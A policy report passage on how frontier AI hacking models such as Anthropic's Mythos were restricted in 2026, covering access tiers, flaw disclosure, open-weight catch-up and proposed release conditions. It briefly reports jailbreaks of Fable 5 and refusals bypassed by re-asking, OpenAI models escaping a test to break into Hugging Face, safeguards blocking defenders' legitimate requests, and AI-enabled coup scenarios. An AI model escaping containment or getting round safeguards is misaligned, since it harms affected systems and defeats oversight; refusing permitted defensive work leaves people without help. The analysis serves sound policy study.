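A real safeguard would require an independent judge to approve each target, and an auditor to check those approvals against a record that neither the agency nor the seller could alter. The agency would also normally have to tell the target once the investigation was over. These measures require institutions that can say no to the government, and some customer countries don't have them. In Poland, prosecutors brought charges only after voters had replaced the government that bought Pegasus.

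## How the strongest AI hacking models were restricted in 2026

Once a spyware company delivers its product to an approved government, it mostly has to trust that government. An AI company can keep more control, because customers can send requests to a model that never leaves the company's servers. On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too good at hacking to release to the public. It instead gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

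### What the model found and who checked it

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. A 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer.

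The makers had patched all three by the time of the announcement. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a hash of the details as proof of what it knew, as Charlie Miller had done with his Linux exploit.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for each stage of the work, covering flaws rated high or critical.

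| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to makers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking by reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, a good result for automated searching, but the model had overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. Anthropic used these rates to project almost 3,900 real high or critical flaws in the whole set. The projection assumes that unchecked flaws are as likely to be real and correctly rated as the checked ones, so it may be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing.

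Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches. Most reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches that makers had released without announcing them. But many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who were already overwhelmed by poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that fix their own code can go much faster. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their software. Customers of a separate product used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, and patched over 2,100 flaws of all kinds in three weeks. For much ordinary software, then, a defender with the authority to change the code may achieve more with a public model than someone without that authority could with a restricted one.

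### How far ahead it was

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills. It combines about 15 sets of tests, most of them about exploits, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

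Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks, although it completed one of them in only three of ten attempts. The simulations had no defenders.

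The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the rise, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version, but that comparison doesn't hold effort constant either.

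The data-transfer tool cURL was a harder test because its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw "no evidence that this setup finds issues" better than the earlier tools did. His result covers one unusually well-checked program, so it doesn't rule out a large gain elsewhere. AISLE, a security start-up, said small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so this weakens Anthropic's claim only a little.

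Epoch AI concluded that the advance in writing exploits was real, but that the practical advance in finding flaws was unclear. If so, the restriction mainly kept attackers from using a model that was better at writing exploits, since public models could already find many flaws. That was still a substantial limit on attackers, because writing an exploit often takes skilled people weeks.

### Who got access, and on what terms

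Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the first 50. Many were in power, water, health care and communications, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had access.

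On October 6 Anthropic replaced this single list with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations. Only organisations can get Red Team Access, named after the teams that test security by breaking in, or Specialized Access, the highest level, which the Glasswing members received. All three include Mythos 5.1, a later model in the same family. Six months after the first announcement, an independent researcher with a paid account could therefore apply to use a Mythos model, though for a narrower range of work than a Glasswing member.

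Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their security work. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability, or legally force the applicant to hand it over. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. NATO reportedly has access despite being a military alliance, but it also has networks to defend. A more serious concern is that Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. That government has its own hackers, and the joint review gives it some influence over which foreign defenders get the best tools.

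The programme is stricter about resale than exploit brokers are. A member may use the model on its own systems but needs separate approval to use it on a customer's. Even then, the member's own staff must operate the model, and the customer gets only a finished product such as a report or patched code. Resale is also harder to hide, because outsiders' use of a member's account would normally leave a record on Anthropic's servers.

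Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and people review requests that its automatic filters flag. Some organisations can use the programme without having their data retained, at least until Anthropic offers a system that stores it in their own cloud accounts. This exemption is understandable for a bank that handles secrets, but it removes much of the monitoring that makes this kind of access safer than handing over software.

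Stolen logins are another weakness. Programs usually log in to a model with a key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic is making Defense Access members stop using such keys by December 15, 2026, and until then their keys expire every week. These measures do less to protect the model's output than the model itself, because any exploit Mythos writes for a member is an ordinary file that an employee can copy or a thief can steal.

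Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Nobody had stolen the models, so keeping them on the companies' servers didn't prevent this.

Whereas Anthropic withheld its general model, OpenAI restricted a specialised one. On April 30 it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), but it sold GPT-5.5, its strongest general model at the time, to the public. By June, Epoch AI noted, the GPT-5.5 launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is mild evidence that a model somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview could be sold with safeguards, though two months is a short time to judge.

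Anthropic and OpenAI now choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in an industry where advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. A small firm that can't pass the two companies' checks has to defend itself with weaker models than its larger competitors use.

### The public version

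On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for the general release of models like Mythos, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that testers had already spent weeks trying to break. The June 2 statement was therefore either out of date or based on a higher standard than the one Anthropic applied to Fable 5.

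Filters on the public models let people review their own code but may block work such as analysing malware or confirming that an exploit works. A "jailbreak" is a way of phrasing a request so that the model answers despite its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work only for particular requests, while a universal one would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually. It therefore kept customer data for 30 days so that it could spot attacks quickly and shut them down.

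The American government stopped the release three days after it began. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The order gave no details, but Anthropic believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this method found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

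Only Anthropic's side of this is public in any detail, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. By August Anthropic was again widening access to Mythos 5, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

The June order shows that a supplier can quickly withdraw a model that stays on its servers, which nobody could have done with EternalBlue. But the order also took the tool away from the defenders it was meant for, who had no say. A hospital network halfway through fixing its software would have had to continue with a weaker tool.

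*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had voluntarily paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with that delay. The pause doesn't necessarily mean that the filters on Fable 5 had failed, since stronger models need better filters.

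### The flaws that AI companies hold

Restricting access to a model leaves open what happens to the flaws it finds. On May 22, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws that it had not yet reported to the software's makers. Several thousand more candidates had not been checked. If they were confirmed at the same rates as earlier candidates, perhaps 2,700 would prove real and serious.

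This is far more than the dozens of zero-days that Healey thought the NSA held in 2016. Unlike an intelligence agency, Anthropic said it wanted to report its 827 as quickly as possible, but that checking them and writing the reports was slowing it down. In the meantime, users are as unprotected as they would be if an agency were keeping the flaws secret.

Other people may also find these flaws in the meantime. At RAND's rate of 0.87% over 90 days, they would find about seven of the 827. At the 13.5% a year implied by RAND's survival estimates, they would find about 29 in the same period. AI has probably raised both numbers. A thief who got into Anthropic's records could take all 827 at once.

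Neither the VEP nor Gold Eagle controls what a company does with such flaws. Anthropic decides for itself which flaws to check first and how fast to send reports to projects that have asked for fewer. It sent 1,129 flaws to the software's makers without checking them first, because the makers preferred to get them straight away.

Its policy is to publish the details 90 days after a discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. This is the industry's usual practice and gives users time to update. The 45-day delay relies on attackers not being able to work out the flaw easily from the patch. That was already doubtful when Hawkes did so for WebP, and it is now much harder to believe. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was given Firefox fixes that were public in the code but had not yet reached users. It turned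 them into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each.

A decade earlier, a broker asked Hacking Team for at least $84,000 for a Firefox exploit. That exploit used a secret flaw, so the prices aren't strictly comparable, but someone who hasn't received the update is just as exposed to either exploit. Withholding the written details for 45 days after a patch therefore protects people much less than sending them the update sooner would.

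### How long the restriction lasts

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. Its developer can't monitor users, improve the filters on existing copies or take those copies back. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past most refusals by asking again. Restricting closed models therefore keeps an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too.

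AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that the leading open-weight model of the time, GLM-5.2, was significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. On October 16 Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

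If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, one should have matched Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so if open-weight models follow the trend without a similar jump, they will need 13 or 14 months, until May or June 2027. GLM-5.3 had probably not caught up, because it already existed in August, less than six months after Mythos Preview. Open-weight models could still catch up before May 2027 if the trend has steepened. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

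Restrictions on Chinese models may not last long either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model. By mid-October, Epoch AI listed it as an open-weight model. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of reproducing known flaws, but leading models already scored close to the maximum on that test, and Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. GLM-5.3 scored lower than both on a harder test of writing exploits.

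Many attackers don't need the strongest model. In September Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. But by November Britain's NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used software that lets AI models carry out a break-in by themselves, much of it written for security testers, as Metasploit was. They ran it with cheap open models or with models they bought access to from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state hackers were using it.

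Resellers get around a restriction without copying the model, because their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. Identity checks and expiring keys make this harder with the restricted models, but ordinary paid models have many more accounts to steal or rent out.

The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers used abilities that Anthropic had never restricted, against organisations that had left a key exposed or a system unprotected, so the rise is poor evidence for or against Project Glasswing. Price matters more for attacks like these. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far into the network, but an attacker can use it to try about seventy organisations for the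 price of one attempt with Opus.

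## What the record implies for closed AI models

A secret exploit breaks into one product, whereas a general-purpose model can find new flaws in many products, write exploits for them and help fix them. The four premises therefore need testing again for restricted models. The comparison between such models and spyware is this report's own, since none of the writers cited below makes it.

### The four premises, applied to a model

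Google and Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed within days of each other, but a leading AI model takes so much money, hardware and staff to build that a company can identify most of its rivals in advance. This is the best argument for keeping a model exclusive, but it only supports expecting a lead of months. Half of the flaws in RAND's collection stayed secret for about five years, while open-weight models will probably match Mythos Preview in little more than a year.

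A short lead can be enough if the holder uses it for repairs. An agency that keeps a zero-day needs exclusivity for as long as it keeps the flaw, but defenders with a restricted model need it only until their fixes are in place. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this as a race. Chosen defenders have to finish before adversaries get a comparable model and before the company releases its own. Suppose that defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, that adversaries get a substitute at a rate of *λ*, and that public release comes after *τ* years. If both rates are constant, the chance that the defenders win is

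*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries when there is no release date, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before the release.

Commey's starting value for *λ* is 0.95, so adversaries need a little over a year on average. Defenders who need six months on average win 52% of the time if the release also comes after six months. Delaying the release to a year raises this to 64%. Keeping the release at six months but cutting the defenders' average to two months raises it from 52% to 84%. With these assumed rates, faster repairs help more than a longer restriction. The formula leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, which would lower all three figures.

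The main objection to relying on exclusivity is that a restriction delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A foreign intelligence agency might steal a model, train its own on the model's outputs or buy access through a reseller, but a small water company can do none of these. If adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, the restriction gives adversaries an advantage over everyone who wasn't granted access. Commey doesn't conclude that companies should publish their models, because publication would also help the many petty criminals who have no substitute.

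A restricted model's biggest advantage over an exploit is that it is easier to contain. Trenchant couldn't recall the components that Peter Williams sold, but a company can cut off users of a model on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends this arrangement for the most capable systems, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access, so that every use can be traced to someone accountable.

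The benefits of keeping a model closed depend on nobody copying its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, warn that restricting a model to a few defenders makes it a valuable target, and that its security depends on contractors and partners as well as the developer. Stealing a model could also do more lasting harm than stealing an exploit. EternalBlue became less useful as people installed the patch, but thieves can keep using a stolen model to look for new flaws.

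But a stolen model loses its advantage once open-weight models catch up. If that happens seven months after launch, a thief who takes the model five months after launch gains a two-month lead over people who wait for the free version. That makes a single theft less serious. But an insider who copied every new model, as Williams kept copying components for three years, would keep the buyer permanently ahead of them.

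Restraint by suppliers has a weaker record. A supplier that runs the model can refuse a customer's requests. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, when Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, the Defense Department responded by classifying the company as a "supply chain risk".

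The NSA gained access to Mythos even though the model was closed. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed the agency among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers there to help. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the engineers work on live operations or only set up the model.

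CISA had no access to Mythos in April, Axios reported. On June 11 the White House was still discussing whether to provide it (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). The NSA, the country's main hacking agency, was therefore more than seven weeks ahead of its civilian defence agency. Breaking into Chinese or Iranian networks is part of the NSA's job, so its use of the model isn't comparable to hacking a journalist. But Anthropic had justified the restriction as a head start for defenders, and outsiders can't check what share of the NSA's use is defensive.

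The last premise, that silence does the public little harm, changes most. A government loses a zero-day once the flaw is patched, but a company can report every flaw its model finds and still keep the model closed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence that this works. It compared 13 American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them.

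The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month also fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, so the share fell because more flaws were disclosed. For example, if a firm goes from disclosing 100 flaws to 250, and attackers exploit two each time, the share falls from 2% to 0.8%. The result shows that publishing many more flaws didn't give attackers more to use, which had been a reasonable fear.

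Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, shifted to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on the chosen organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached software that Mythos never examined.

Mosk couldn't see whether users installed the patches, and Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random. Users of excluded companies' products also got less protection. The restriction can therefore help get flaws fixed, but only those that somebody reports. In May, Anthropic was still holding hundreds of confirmed flaws.

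### One model, four holders

Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws in a popular phone on January 1, and its weights never leak. The phone's maker takes two months to patch a flaw after learning of it. An unreported flaw stays unpatched all year unless someone catches an attack that uses it. A "flaw-month" is one flaw going unpatched for one month.

| Holder of the model | Who can use the flaws | What the holder tells the maker | Flaw-months in the year |
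|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit broker | Anyone it sells to | Nothing | 1,200 |
| Spyware company | Its government customers | Nothing, but researchers report five flaws on July 1 | 1,180 |
| Intelligence agency | Its own hackers | 91 of the 100 | 290 |
| Maker's bug-finding team | Nobody else, unless they find them independently | Everything | 200 |

The agency's figure of 91 comes from the NSA's claim about its disclosure rate, and the other figures are invented. The weights are secret in every row, so secrecy can't explain why users are exposed six times as long under the broker as under the maker. The difference comes from who has access and what they have to disclose.

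The count makes the agency look better than it should, because the nine flaws it keeps are probably among the most useful. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that a state with enough computing power could search a target's software whenever it needed a way in, instead of keeping a stockpile. It could then use a flaw before a review board that meets monthly had discussed it. A spyware company now needs months to replace an exploit broken by a patch, but with a model that can search software this way, it might need only days.

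Publishing the weights would also change the results, but not always in the same direction. If the broker's model became public, the phone's maker could run it too, which might cut the total from 1,200 flaw-months towards 200, but criminals would also be searching. If the maker's model became public on January 1, users would still wait two months for patches, and attackers could find the flaws in the meantime. Requiring the broker to report every flaw within a month would cut its total to 300 flaw-months without publishing anything.

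It would also ruin the broker's business. IAPS notes that researchers who find critical flaws can earn more by selling them to brokers, criminals or states than by reporting them, so voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. Some organisations also combine these roles. Anthropic supplies both software makers and the NSA, so a rule based on company type would miss one side of its work.

### Who concludes what

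Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt favour restricted access because it gives defenders a head start. They want the American government to extend that access to federal agencies and the operators of essential services, which the companies' own programmes have mostly left out. They acknowledge that a hospital that can't shut down its systems to patch them gains little from a longer list of flaws, and that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

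The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading "brittle". Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI has no such bottleneck. They expect restrictions to delay the spread by a few months at most. A longer delay would require ever stricter controls, which would eventually extend to open-weight models and published research. They would rather fund security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids.

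Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some flaws. These tools were free, and defenders used them well. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because such tools missed the WebP flaw for years and Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. Resilience also takes a long time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at the coordination it requires.

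Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, argues for wide defensive access. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests, so they had to run the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Defenders can also lose a hosted model overnight, as they did in June, when the American export order restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. But Aspen Digital thinks access isn't enough, because giving models to people who can't check the results "delivers noise without signal".

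These positions differ less than they seem to, since nobody here expects a restriction to last long. In Commey's race, the defenders' speed matters a great deal, and spending on resilience would make them faster. Without that spending, defenders waste much of the time that a restriction gains them.

Another objection to closed models is that they could concentrate power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that if future AI surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy, a few officials or executives with sole access could use it to seize power, for example by taking control of a country's military robots. Publishing such a model could arm terrorists, so Forethought recommends sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted parties who can watch each other. For hacking, it recommends giving access first to those who secure critical systems, and having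 several parties check that they patch the flaws they find and don't exploit them.

This supports a programme like Project Glasswing in principle. But *The Coup That Arrived Early* objects that Forethought gives no clean way to distinguish a responsible restricted release from a dangerous concentration of access. The spyware record suggests one practical test is whether anyone outside the group with access can find out what its members do. It also suggests that harm starts well before a coup. In Poland, ordinary spyware was enough to read the messages of the opposition's campaign manager before an election.

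### Conditions for a restricted release

Five conditions would guard against the failures that closed exploits and spyware have had, and outsiders could check whether a company meets them.

The restriction should have an end date, which the company can extend only by publishing its reasons. American agencies reconsider a retained flaw once a year, which is too slow for a model whose lead may last about that long. Six months would be a reasonable first limit. Hospitals might not have finished patching by then, and a company can't take back weights it has published, so at the deadline it should widen access to the hosted model without releasing the weights. Anthropic widened access voluntarily in June and again in October.

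Every user of a closed model, including government agencies, should have to report confirmed flaws to the software's maker within a fixed time, and the model's supplier should publish how many flaws it still holds. Some volunteer developers have already asked for fewer reports, so the rule would need to let them control how quickly reports arrive. Intelligence agencies would probably demand an exemption, but publishing the number of exempt flaws would at least show how much of the model's work was for attack. The duty should apply whether or not the company has released the model. A rule that began only at release would miss powerful systems that a company uses only internally, a gap the America First Policy Institute calls the "undisclosed-models loophole".

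The supplier also needs a complete record of who used the model and for what, which neither it nor the user can alter. Mosk notes that Anthropic never named most of the organisations it gave access to. Publishing the names would help attackers choose targets, and detailed logs could expose a bank's secrets. The supplier could give the full record to an auditor and publish only the number of users by country and type. It could also publish how it chooses users, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends for export controls on AI.

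An outside auditor should be able to examine that record and publish findings without the supplier's approval. Bruce Schneier and David Lie call for independent audits in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), because one private company is deciding whose systems get defended first. Anthropic had mostly published its successes, and they also want figures on overall performance, including false alarms. It is hard to find an auditor that is both skilled and independent. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skills, but Axios reported that British intelligence got access to Mythos through it. An auditor that gives intelligence agencies access to a model can't credibly report on those agencies, so at least one auditor should not supply anyone who uses the model in operations.

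People harmed through a restricted model should be able to find out and claim compensation. WhatsApp won damages from NSO, but the El Faro journalists have so far won nothing, and most other victims have no company with WhatsApp's resources to sue for them. Suppliers would object that liability could make them refuse risky but worthwhile customers, such as hospitals with old equipment. Limiting liability to cases where a supplier ignored warnings or failed to keep records would answer much of this objection.

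Proof is harder, because an exploit written by a model looks like any other file once it leaves the server. The supplier could keep a hash of every exploit its model writes and let laboratories such as Citizen Lab check whether code from a victim's phone matches. Changing a single character would defeat this check, so it would mostly catch careless attackers. Keeping the code as well would allow a closer comparison, but would also create an archive of working exploits worth stealing.
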